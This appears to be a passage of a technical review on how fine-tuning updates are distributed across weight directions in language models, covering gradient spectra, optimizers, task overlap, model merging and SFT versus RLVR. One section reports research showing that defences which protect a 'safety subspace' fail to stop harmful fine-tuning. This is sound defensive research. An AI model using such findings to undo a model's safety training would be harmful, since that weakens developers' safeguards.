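Common words cause part of this concentration. When Huang and colleagues divided each token's loss by the token's frequency, the largest singular value in the smallest model fell by more than 25%. Shuffling the words within each sentence raised the leading singular values by up to 75%. They argue that because a trained model has learned grammatical order, text without it produces large corrections in the same few directions. This might also explain why Altaf found the most concentrated updates with scrambled Wikipedia text, which frequent words alone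 could not explain. The comparison is imperfect because Altaf shuffled whole articles and measured the total update, while Huang and colleagues measured single gradients.

The gradient's singular values have no clear cutoff below the strongest directions. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) found that between a few and about 20 directions hold half of the gradient's energy in two Pythia models. After that the singular values decline smoothly, and around rank 128 each is only about 0.5% larger than the next. When Thomas split a batch in half and computed the top 128 output directions from each half, only about 39 of them recurred. This follows from a standard result in matrix theory that noise can freely rotate singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal.

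Averaging over more data did not solve the problem, because the tail is mostly real signal spread over many directions and shrinks more slowly than noise would. So a gradient has a few strong directions that one can identify reliably, but which directions make up the top 128 depends partly on the batch. Some of the 50 directions behind the 65% overlap may also depend on the batch, though Thomas looked at the output side and Sondej and colleagues at the input side.

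### A layer that learns by least squares

A linear layer with a squared-error loss shows how uneven gradients turn into uneven change over many steps. Let the activations be fixed, with mean zero, and suppose the layer ought to output W\*x for some target matrix W\*. The loss is half the average squared error:

L = ½ E‖(W − W\*)x‖²

The output gradient at a token is (W − W\*)x. Averaging its outer product with x gives

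G = (W − W\*)Σ, where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are the principal components of the activations, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along those components.

Write D for the remaining error W − W\*. A gradient step replaces D with D − ηDΣ. Because Σvₖ = λₖvₖ, the effect along component k is simple:

Dvₖ → (1 − ηλₖ)Dvₖ

The error in each direction shrinks independently. After s steps, it is (1 − ηλₖ)ˢ times its initial value, which is close to exp(−λₖt) when the steps are small, with t = ηs. Training has therefore completed about 1 − exp(−λₖt) of the required change in that direction.

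If three directions have variances 100, 10 and 1, then 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 (t = 0.05) complete 99% of the change in the first direction, 39% in the second and 5% in the third. The table shows the same example for shorter and longer training. Its last column assumes that all three directions need a change of the same size.

| t | Variance 100 | Variance 10 | Variance 1 | Share of the update's energy in the first direction |
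|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 39% | 5% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 47% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 33% |

At the start of training, the weight change in each direction is proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction, so the energy of the change is proportional to the variance squared. The early update is therefore more concentrated than the activations.

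The loss barely reflects how much the low-variance directions still have to change. Each direction contributes to the loss in proportion to its variance, so at t = 0.05 the loss has fallen by 96%, although the third direction still needs 95% of its change. Stopping training when the loss levels off will therefore usually produce an update concentrated in a few directions.

Raising the learning rate η speeds up the slow directions only up to a point. Once η exceeds 2/λ₁, each step overshoots so far in the first direction that the error there grows. Huang and colleagues derive a related limit for language models, in which gradient noise in the strongest directions restricts the best learning rate for all the others. Xiao and colleagues obtain the same exponential law for relearning.

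### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that every direction needs to change. If W already gives the right response along v₁, no systematic gradient arises in that direction, however large the variance is. In the example, 98% of the update's energy at t = 0.05 would then lie in the second direction.

This is a serious complication for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. By the same law, pretraining has had the most time to fit the high-variance directions, so what remains to be learned from ordinary text should lie mostly in lower-variance ones. A new task can still require changes in high-variance directions, for instance if it involves different behaviour on familiar input, but we can't determine whether it does from the variances alone.

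The derivation also assumes that training stops early. By t = 5 in the example, the three directions have nearly equal energy. Long training therefore removes the concentration caused by differences in learning speed, and any remaining concentration must come from the target.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, can make the imbalance permanent. With a penalty of (μ/2)‖W‖² added to the loss, the response along component k settles at λₖ/(λₖ + μ) of its target. For μ = 1, the three directions end at 99%, 91% and 50%. The effect is usually small in fine-tuning. In AdamW, the version of the Adam optimizer that applies decay separately from the gradient, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay coefficient of 0.1 shrink W by about 0.1% over 1,000 steps. This shrinkage adds to the update a small negative multiple of W, which has the same singular vectors as W.

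The activations don't stay fixed either, since the earlier layers are training too. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models with different batch sizes to the same loss, and the models' activations ended up with different variance profiles. The profiles were much more alike between runs that differed only in their random seed. So the variances in the rate law depend partly on the training procedure. These models were trained from scratch, and a short fine-tuning run presumably changes the activations less.

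Xiao and colleagues handle the complication by linearising the model around its starting weights. They also assume that a gradient step on one token moves every other token's representation by about the same multiple of the first token's error signal. These assumptions make the algebra tractable, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis leaves out nonlinear dynamics.

### The claim that training happens in a tiny subspace

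The idea that learning takes place in a few directions is older than large language models. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. In image classifiers, the gradient soon lay almost entirely in the subspace spanned by the top few eigenvectors, about one per class. The paper suggested that learning might happen in this subspace too.

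The least-squares layer connects this claim to activation variance. If W changes only in its response to vₖ, the loss has curvature λₖ along that change. The Hessian's directions of highest curvature are therefore the changes to W whose input directions have the highest variance. This identity doesn't hold exactly in deep networks, but it shows why the two literatures describe similar behaviour.

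Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested whether learning happens within the dominant subspace of the Hessian. They trained small classifiers, including a transformer, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch at each step. Once the gradient lay almost entirely in the dominant subspace, they deleted everything outside it from each later step, and the loss stopped falling. When they instead deleted the part inside the subspace, which was most of the gradient, training went on as well as before.

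Noise from the random batches explains why the gradient aligns with the steep directions of the loss. The loss can be pictured as a steep-sided valley whose floor slopes gently downwards. Training quickly reaches the floor, but each batch knocks the weights slightly up one side. Because the sides are steep, the next gradient step points mostly back across the valley, although the remaining progress lies along it. When Song and colleagues switched to computing the gradient from all the data, its alignment with the steep directions disappeared at once.

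The worked example behaves the same way. At t = 0.05, the systematic gradient (variance times remaining error) has size 0.7 in the first direction, 6.1 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Learning is now fastest in the second direction, but batch noise is still strongest in the first. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) found a similar pattern in the weight matrices of a 124-million-parameter language model. The gradient noise often had top singular values larger than the whole signal, and its strongest directions were nearly orthogonal to those of the signal.

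Later experiments still don't support the original claim, but they suggest that the dominant part of each update helps keep training stable. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the part of each step inside the dominant subspace hardly affected the speed of learning, while rescaling the rest affected it strongly. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the dominant part from the very first step. Accuracy was often as good as with SGD, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

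Training can succeed within some small subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions by how strongly a small change in the initial weights affects the final ones. Training worked when restricted to about 300 of the directions in which it normally damps such changes. When restricted to directions in which the changes pass through almost unaltered, it failed unless there were thousands of those directions. So the steepest directions of the Hessian are the wrong ones to choose for low-dimensional training.

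A direction that is strong in one gradient need not be strong in the weight update ΔW. Over many steps, noise that pushes the weights back and forth largely cancels, while a weak but consistent gradient accumulates.

### What the optimizer changes

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with large and small gradients therefore take steps of similar size. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Unlearning* that without the averaging, the update depends only on the sign of each entry of the gradient G.

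When an optimizer uses only the signs of the gradient, its updates need not lie along the training activations. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) analyzes a single training example with activation x and target output y, starting from W = 0. Sign descent converges to a matrix whose input direction is sign(x). If x = (10, 1), that direction is (1, 1), about 39° away from x. Gradient descent would leave the response to the orthogonal input (1, −10) at zero, but sign descent changes it to −0.82y. Adam only roughly follows sign descent, but the example shows that sign-based updates can change a model's response to inputs orthogonal to its training activations.

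Adam can make updates less concentrated than raw gradients while still suppressing the weaker directions. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* reports that AdamW's updates had more even singular values than the raw gradients. Huang and colleagues found that Adam shrinks updates in the weaker directions compared with scaling those directions on their own, which would make the updates about 100 times larger. This happens because the strongest 1.5% of directions supply about 97% of the energy in Adam's average of squared gradients, and so set the divisor for the rest.

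Muon, a newer optimizer, goes much further. If the averaged gradient has the SVD UΣVᵀ (where Σ now holds its singular values), Muon steps along an approximation of UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal. In the least-squares example, if the three required changes have equal size and affect perpendicular outputs, Muon makes equal progress on all three at every step, so what the layer learns first no longer depends on variance. Choi and colleagues use such steps for unlearning.

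Several comparisons show that the choice of optimizer leaves a mark on trained models:

- Qu and colleagues pretrained two models of 561 million parameters, and the attention matrices of the Muon model had a clearly higher stable rank than those of the Adam model.
- *Muon^p* (2026) restores some of the differences in strength that Muon removes, and the effective rank of the model's matrices then falls faster during training.
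- *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that under AdamW, output matrices that start at zero gain rank slowly and are still gaining it when training ends.
- *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) finds that AdamW sharply lowers the stable rank of a small language model but not of a comparable vision model, so the data matter as well.

These results concern models trained from scratch and mostly describe W rather than the fine-tuning update. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) comes closer because it measures the weight changes that LoRA produces, but it also studies pretraining. Applying Muon separately to the two LoRA factors gave a less even spectrum than approximating a Muon step for their product.

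Evening out the strengths doesn't guarantee a better fine-tuned model. Qu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics problems. It scored 61.7% on GSM8K with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Even updates are probably not harmful in themselves, because Adam did worse than Muon on a model pretrained with Muon. With LoRA, Llama 2-7B scored about 59.6% with either optimizer, which supports the view of Qu and colleagues that a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers does more damage when the update is less constrained.

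### How well the rate law fits a real update

Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for 50 steps on text about hazardous biology and measured how the update's energy was distributed across the 400 strongest principal components of the activations. The top ten components held between 5% and 12% of the energy within those 400, depending on the layer, and the top 50 held between 17% and 27%. An even spread would put 2.5% in the top ten and 12.5% in the top 50. The update favours high-variance directions, but only by a factor of about two to five for the top ten and about 1.4 to 2.2 for the top 50.

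The rate law predicts that a short run of gradient descent, with equal change needed in every direction, will produce an update more concentrated than the activations. The measured update was less concentrated. In the earliest layer, the top ten components held 19% of the activation variance but only 5% of the update's energy. In layer 9, the figures were 28% and 12%. The true gap is larger, because the update's shares were calculated from the energy in its top 400 components alone. The optimizer could be responsible, or the high-variance directions may already have been right and needed less change. The measurement can't separate these causes, but it suggests treating the law as a description of a tendency rather than a way to calculate the shape of an update.

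The law also does not favour the leading singular vectors of W. The original weights enter the gradient only through the error W − W\*, so a large singular value does not by itself make a direction change faster. In the two-by-two example from the start, the activations have variance 100 along W's weaker input direction and 1 along its stronger one. If both directions need to change, gradient descent with t = 0.05 would complete 99% of the change along the weaker direction and 5% along the stronger. In a trained model, the directions of high activation variance partly coincide with the leading directions of W, so updates might follow the leading directions anyway, but only measurements of the updates can show whether they do.

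## Why different tasks change the same directions

Gradient descent tends to change a layer most along the high-variance directions of its activations. If those directions are similar for all kinds of text, updates for unrelated tasks may change the same directions. Premise 3 of the argument for editing elsewhere is that they do. Most tests of this premise compare the leading directions of the update ΔW. Others compare gradients or activations, and part of the best-known study measures the original weights.

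### Measuring overlap

To compare two updates, researchers take the k strongest output directions of each, put them in the columns of matrices U₁ and U₂, and compute

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / k

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) explains the result as the mean squared cosine of the principal angles. It is 1 when the two subspaces coincide and 0 when they are orthogonal. For the floor and the 30° ramp used earlier to illustrate principal angles, it is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875.

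Two random planes in three dimensions already overlap by 0.67 on average, so that figure is less high than it sounds. A random unit vector in m dimensions has, on average, k/m of its squared length inside a given k-dimensional subspace, so the chance level is k/m. It therefore depends on the shape of the matrix. For the top 16 output directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, chance is 0.018 for a matrix with 896 outputs but 0.125 for the attention matrices with only 128.

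Overlap ignores the sign of an update. If ΔW = UΣVᵀ, then −ΔW = UΣ(−V)ᵀ, which has the same output directions, so an update and its reversal overlap perfectly. Output-side overlap also ignores which inputs trigger each direction, so the updates uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ have an overlap of 1 even if v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal. The cosine between two updates, flattened into vectors, avoids both problems. It is −1 for an update and its reversal. For two rank-one updates, it is the cosine between their output directions times the cosine between their input directions, so it is large only if both match.

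### Fine-tuning runs on different data

Altaf calculated both measures for the fine-tuning runs on instructions, Wikipedia, code and scrambled Wikipedia, and for the preference runs with real and half-swapped labels. The overlaps are for the top 16 output directions, averaged over matrices.

| Pair of runs | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
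| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.189 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.080 | 0.329 |
| Code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.083 | 0.337 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Instructions and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
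| Wikipedia and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| DPO, two seeds | 0.28 | – | 0.084 | – |
| DPO and half-swapped DPO | 0.27 | – | 0.040 | – |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 | – | – |

On Qwen, runs on different data overlap by 0.20–0.22, which is about five times the chance level but only about three directions out of 16. Runs on the same kind of data, with different seeds and samples, overlap by only 0.26–0.32. This is expected, because noise can freely rotate singular vectors of similar strength, as Thomas found for gradients.

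Repeated runs on the same data show the most overlap we can expect in practice. After subtracting chance overlap, runs on different data reach about two thirds of that level on Qwen, but only a quarter on SmolLM2. So most of the directions that recur between runs are common to all the data on Qwen, but specific to the data on SmolLM2. We can't tell from two small models which result is typical.

*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) uses a similar ceiling. It divides the overlap between adapters that learned from different teacher models by the overlap between adapters that differ only in their data. It also finds a shared region of about seven or eight directions, each of which lies on average more than half inside an adapter's update subspace.

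The cosines for different data are close to zero. Altaf concludes that these overlaps reflect directions that fine-tuning uses in general, not agreement between the updates. Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weak form here, because unrelated tasks share some output directions of ΔW but don't make the same change along them.

The preference runs show how much the sign can matter. The first real run overlaps almost as much with the half-swapped control, which had no net preference to learn, as with the second real run. But the second real run has a cosine of 0.084 with the first and 0.001 with the control, although it shares 16% of its training pairs with each. The difference in cosine doesn't prove that the two real runs learned the same general preference. The shared pairs had the same labels in both real runs, which alone could produce some of the agreement, whereas about half of them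 were reversed in the control.

### What related facts have in common

Weight changes for single facts can be far more similar than those for whole datasets. Sondej and colleagues computed the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in Llama-3.2-1B and compared it with the gradients for unlearning other facts, without training the model. They used the signed cosine, so a high value means that a small step to unlearn one fact would also weaken the other.

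The cosine similarity between the gradient for the Paris fact and those for facts about other capitals reached 84%. Translations of the Paris fact reached about 50% in German and Spanish, which have similar words for "is", but the match was weak in Russian and Portuguese. Unrelated types of fact, such as that water contains hydrogen, reached 7–10%. A different capital fact in the same English sentence pattern was thus closer to the original than the same fact in another language. If a single token dominated each gradient, a cosine of 84% would require the activations and the output gradients each to match by about 92%.

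*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports more sharing between languages. Its unlearning method extracts a weight subspace for a fact in each language, after contrasting it with unrelated control tasks. In the multilingual model Aya-23, the subspaces for different languages overlap substantially, apart from a language-specific remainder. The evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that mostly keeps neighbours together but doesn't preserve angles, so it gives no measure of overlap to compare with chance. The two results may not conflict, because they come from different models and only this one removes what the fact has in common with other tasks.

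Activations give some idea of what related texts share. Sondej and colleagues took the principal components of Llama-3.2-3B's activations on text about hazardous biology and multiplied them by the model's output matrix to score every token. In the first layer, one strong component separated common words such as "the", "a" and "in" from "viruses" and "pathogens". Strong components in later layers gave high scores to broad topic words such as "virus", "RNA", "outbreaks" and "infection". For text about hacking, the high-scoring words included "exploit", "payloads" and "malicious".

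A change along such a direction would affect any text about viruses, harmful or not. The 400th component gave only unrelated fragments such as "Hend" and "avage". Sondej and colleagues treat this as uninformative, since a direction can encode something specific without matching any single token. The method also assumes that a direction has the same meaning in an early layer as at the output, so the words from the first layer are less reliable than those from later layers.

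### The universal subspace hypothesis

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) propose that networks with the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their task, data or starting weights. They analysed over 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, 500 vision transformers (image models) and 50 versions of Llama-3-8B. For each layer, they stacked the matrices from all the models in a collection, subtracted an average and computed an SVD.

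In the Mistral collection, most of the variance lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer. When Kaushik and colleagues projected adapters onto these shared directions, the adapters still worked well, even for tasks whose adapters were not in the stack. Adapters projected onto the leftover directions worked much worse.

LoRA adapters can share directions because they started from the same random initialisation, rather than because of what they learned. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, trained adapters for Llama 2-7B on classification and on summarisation. The A factors were very similar when two runs used the same random seed, but not when the seeds differed, even if both runs learned the same task. The B factors were more alike across tasks and seeds.

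LoRA adapters trained on different tasks can have similar A factors because they started from the same A. LoRA usually starts with a random A and with B at zero. The gradient for A is BᵀG, where G is the gradient for the full matrix, so A receives no gradient at first, and Ban and Ji found that it stays close to its starting value. A stack of rank-16 adapters that all started from the same A would therefore show about 16 strong directions among its A factors even if the tasks had nothing in common. Similar B factors are better evidence that tasks share directions, because the gradient for B is GAᵀ, whose columns are mixtures of output gradients whatever A is.

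Full models pose another problem because the stack contains W instead of ΔW. When Kaushik and colleagues decompose one side of a matrix at a time, the average they subtract has a single value per row or column, so most of a common base model remains in the stack. Post-training updates usually have less than 2% of the base model's energy, so a subspace shared by fine-tuned versions of one model may be mostly the leading directions of the W they inherited. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their centring departs from their theory, which they offer as motivation, not proof.

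Networks trained separately from scratch are a better test of the hypothesis, because shared pretrained weights can't explain their similarities. Kaushik and colleagues trained nine ResNet-50 image classifiers this way on different datasets. Projecting the networks onto a shared subspace reduced their average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.9%. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, but it would be weaker if a random subspace of the same size did about as well. Image classifiers may also be a poor guide to updates in language models.

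They also trained models on new tasks inside subspaces taken from other models. On six language-understanding tasks, a RoBERTa model trained this way averaged 84.0%, compared with 83.7% for ordinary LoRA. A vision transformer with 10,000 trainable parameters scored 90.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% when all 86 million were trained. The gap was larger on a flower dataset, where the scores were 90.1% and 98.8%. These results show that the shared directions are useful, but they are weaker evidence that the directions are special, because Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning also works in random subspaces.

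Altaf's measurements of full fine-tuning in small language models are evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that every task uses the same 16 directions per layer. If that were true, the top-16 overlap between tasks would be close to 1, but it is 0.12–0.22. A weaker version, that each task uses its own part of a larger common subspace, could still be true.

### Interference between merged models

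Merging combines fine-tuned models by adding their updates to the same base weights, which gives W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ for two models. On an input x from the first task, the second update adds ΔW₂x to the layer's output. Two tasks can therefore interfere at a layer only if one task's inputs overlap with the input directions of the other task's update, even when the two updates have similar output directions. The output-side overlaps in the table don't measure this input overlap.

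Some experimental evidence suggests that sharing causes interference. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the model components that matter for each of two tasks, freezes the shared ones and fine-tunes the rest on the first task. Compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, this improved performance on the second task by 2% to 84% in every combination of model and tasks. Freezing any components limits how much a model can change, so the comparison would ideally also include freezing the same number of unshared components. The experiment also froze parts of the network rather than singular directions within a matrix.

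Ban and Ji studied a setting where eight participants, each with a different language task, regularly average part of their adapters. The mean score across all tasks was 66.3 when they averaged the B factors and 44.3 when they averaged the A factors. B may be easier to share because it contains output directions that many tasks can use. A changes little during training, so averaging it shares little of what the participants have learned.

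Other merging methods try to separate the useful part of an update from the part that interferes. Zhang and colleagues keep the strongest directions of a reinforcement-learning update and project them onto the leading directions of W. The projected update is U(UᵀΔWV)Vᵀ, where U and V here contain the leading output and input directions of W. When a mathematics model and a coding model were merged after this step, the result outperformed each specialist in its own field, at both 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Projecting the update of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on several fields at once raised its coding scores by about 1 to 1.5 points without reducing its mathematics ability.

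This is some evidence against premise 4, which says that changes in the dominant directions of W are the ones that disturb other abilities. The method reduced interference by discarding the parts of the updates outside those directions. But the projection also shrinks the updates, and Altaf's comparison with Timber showed that shrinking alone can help. Merging updates that were instead shrunk evenly in all directions would show how much the choice of directions contributes.

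### The search for a safety subspace

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety training changes a distinct set of directions. If so, developers could stop later training from changing those directions without making the model less useful. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They took the weight update that turned each base model into its aligned version, or the update from their own fine-tuning on safe replies, and used its leading directions as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safe models on mathematics, harmful replies or a mixture of both.

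The candidate directions strengthened both kinds of learning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, training on the mixture raised GSM8K accuracy from 47% to about 60% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a 1-to-5 scale. Keeping only the part of that update inside the top half of the candidate directions gave 55% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.80, compared with 52% and 1.68 for a random half. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the candidate directions, mathematical performance fell more than when they removed random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. A defence that blocks these directions would therefore reduce usefulness more than one that blocks random directions, without improving safety more.

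The top candidate directions, a quarter of the directions, held about a quarter of the new updates' energy, so their share was not unusual. The strongest directions of the different updates still overlapped more than chance would predict. These results are compatible because the few strongest directions of an update hold only a small part of its energy.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole updates to look for a safety subspace outside the candidates. If one existed, they reasoned, the harmful update should overlap most with the alignment update, because harmful training undoes alignment. Instead, it overlapped most with the mathematics update. They reversed the sign of the alignment update before comparing, but their measure ignores sign, so the reversal had no effect. The test therefore can't detect whether harmful training pushes the model backwards along the alignment directions.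 The mathematics and harmful updates also started from the same model and used the same training procedure, unlike the developers' alignment update.

The result for the researchers' own safety tuning is harder to dismiss. That update overlapped much more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one, even though the safe and harmful replies came from the same dataset. The amount of training may have contributed, because there were 20,000 mathematics problems and only 4,000 harmful replies.

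These experiments are good evidence against defences that filter updates by their leading directions. They provide less evidence about whether safety depends on a weaker direction, or on the sign of the change along a shared direction. Measuring the signed cosine similarity between the harmful and alignment updates would be a simple next step.

### Separating the explanations

At least four things could make different tasks change the same directions, and they predict overlap in different places.

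| Explanation | Where the overlap should appear | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics: most text activates the same high-variance directions | Input directions of ΔW | Keep the answers and change the inputs |
| Pretrained weights: the base model sends back similar error signals for every task | Mainly output directions, and only with a common base model | Train on the same tasks from random weights |
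| Output format: the tasks need the same common words or style of answer | Output directions | Keep the inputs and change the answers |
| Training procedure: the runs use the same optimizer, loss or starting adapter | Either side | Keep the data and the base model and change the procedure |

Different kinds of text share high-variance directions. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the top ten components for biology text also account for 17% of the variance of ordinary Wikipedia text, and in a middle layer they account for 12%. If the variance were spread evenly across all directions, any ten would hold about 0.3%.

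The average activation may matter even more. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) splits what a LoRA adapter adds to a layer into a constant part, ΔWμ, where μ is the average activation, and a remainder that varies with the input. Across 18 models, the constant part held 89% of the energy, and on its own it preserved 85% of the adapters' gains on 17 tasks. Adapters with random weights also moved the hidden states of different inputs in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.84 to the average shift, compared with 0.91 for trained adapters. So the constant shift comes largely from the activations, whose average is large enough that almost any update will produce such a shift.

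Gröger and colleagues compared inputs within each task but not between tasks. If the average activation is similar between tasks, the tasks' updates could easily share that input direction while shifting the output differently. However, the constant part is not essential, because adapters kept 61% of their gains without it.

If input statistics were the main cause, overlap should be highest on the input side of ΔW. Altaf found higher overlap on the output side for runs on different data, although part of the gap arises because the chance level in the Qwen matrices is lower on the input side (about 0.016) than on the output side (about 0.04). *Domain Arithmetic* (2026) also provides evidence against inputs as the main cause. In robot-control models, updates for the same task aligned strongly across visual environments, whereas updates for different tasks were only slightly more alike when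 the environment was the same.

On the output side, the update from training on scrambled text overlaps with the instruction update by 0.17 on Qwen, not much below the 0.20–0.22 for pairs of real datasets. A model learns little from scrambled text beyond word frequencies, so a shared skill can't explain most of that overlap. One possible cause is a general push towards frequent words, which Altaf found in several of the updates. Another is the common base model, because all the runs on Qwen started from the same weights.

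Updates to the same base model can differ in direction even when the training data is the same, because the loss also matters. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained one model on the same reasoning data with six different losses. SFT and two variants that filter or reweight the answers by reward gave almost the same update, with cosines of at least 0.97, while DPO's update lay in an orthogonal subspace. The 0.97 is far above the 0.19 for Altaf's two instruction runs, probably because Nikolich and colleagues changed only the loss, whereas Altaf changed both the seed and the data sample.

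None of these comparisons changes the optimizer while keeping the data and the base model fixed. Adam could create some overlap by itself, because it changes which directions an update uses. Training the same base model on each of two tasks, once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent, would show how much of the overlap depends on Adam.

In model editing, input-side overlap matters more than output-side overlap, for the same reason as in merging. Researchers usually report output-side overlap, which can therefore overstate how much two tasks will interfere with each other.

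## Whether updates follow the leading directions of the original weights

Here, "leading directions" refers to the leading singular vectors of the original weights W, not those of the update ΔW. Gradient descent learns fastest along the high-variance directions of a layer's activations, which only partly coincide with W's leading directions. Yet Zhu and colleagues report that training methods differ sharply, with SFT changing the leading directions and RLVR avoiding them. If so, premise 2, that updates concentrate in the dominant directions, would hold for SFT but not for RLVR.

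The claim that RLVR avoids the leading directions can mean that it rotates them less than SFT does, or that it puts a smaller share of its change in them than expected by chance. The evidence for less rotation is good, but a small update rotates them little whichever directions it changes.

### The three-gate explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain the split by three "gates" that an RLVR update passes through. The first limits its size. RLVR trains a model on answers the model has just produced, and most versions clip or penalise large changes in an answer's probability. This limits the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model before and after a step. If a step may use a divergence of at most K, and μ is the lowest curvature of the divergence among the directions the step uses, then approximately

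‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

SFT has no such limit, because it pulls the model towards text that came from elsewhere.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. Under the same limit on divergence, the weights can move further in directions that affect the model's outputs less. Zhu and colleagues argue that the steps therefore end up in directions with little effect on the outputs, and that the leading directions of W have a large effect. The third gate is bf16 rounding, which erases the smallest changes and makes the update look sparse.

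The argument depends on the second gate, which has the weakest support. Limiting a step's length doesn't determine its direction, so a short step can still point in a sensitive direction. Sensitivity also depends on the activations. In the least-squares layer, the curvature along an input direction equals the activation variance along that direction, regardless of W's singular values. Measuring curvature in large reasoning models would take too much compute, so Zhu and colleagues use large entries of a low-rank approximation of W as a proxy.

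### How far a small update can rotate W

A theorem that Per-Åke Wedin published in 1972 limits the rotation. Let θ be the largest principal angle between the top k singular directions of W before and after training. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use,

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update, and the denominator is the gap between the last singular value inside the group and the first one outside it. (The exact theorem takes the two singular values from different matrices, which matters little for small updates.) The limit applies to both input and output directions.

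The two-by-two matrix from the start has singular values 6.7 and 2.2, so the gap between them is 4.5. An update of strength 0.5 can rotate its leading directions by at most about 6°, and an update of strength 0.005 by at most about 0.06°. These limits hold for updates in any direction, so the theorem is not evidence that a small update avoids any particular direction.

Measuring rotation also misses some changes in the leading directions. Adding 0.5u₁v₁ᵀ to the matrix puts the whole update in the leading direction, but rotates nothing and only raises σ₁ from 6.7 to 7.2. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measure spectral drift, the change in the vector of singular values relative to that vector's original norm, which would detect this update. But both measures almost entirely miss a small change that connects one leading direction to another, such as a small multiple of u₁v₂ᵀ when k is at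 least 2. This change leaves the top-k subspace in place and barely affects the singular values.

### The difference in size

Zhu and colleagues compared SFT and RLVR in three settings. In Qwen3-8B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RLVR left the leading subspaces and singular values almost unchanged, while SFT rotated the subspaces and shifted the singular values much more.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured the sizes of many of the same updates. The table shows some of their results, averaged over matrices where a model has many. Size is the norm of ΔW as a share of the norm of W, and the last column is the largest change in any singular value as a share of σ₁.

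| Starting model | Training | Size of ΔW | Largest singular-value change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 29% | 8.63% |
| The resulting SFT model | RLVR | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT | 19.2% | 7.92% |
| The resulting SFT model | RLVR, two runs | 0.1%, 0.5% | 0.01%, 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PPO | 0.1% | 0.01% |

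The updates compared on Qwen3-8B differ in size by a factor of 145. For small updates, rotation grows roughly in proportion to size, so this difference alone would make RLVR rotate W far less.

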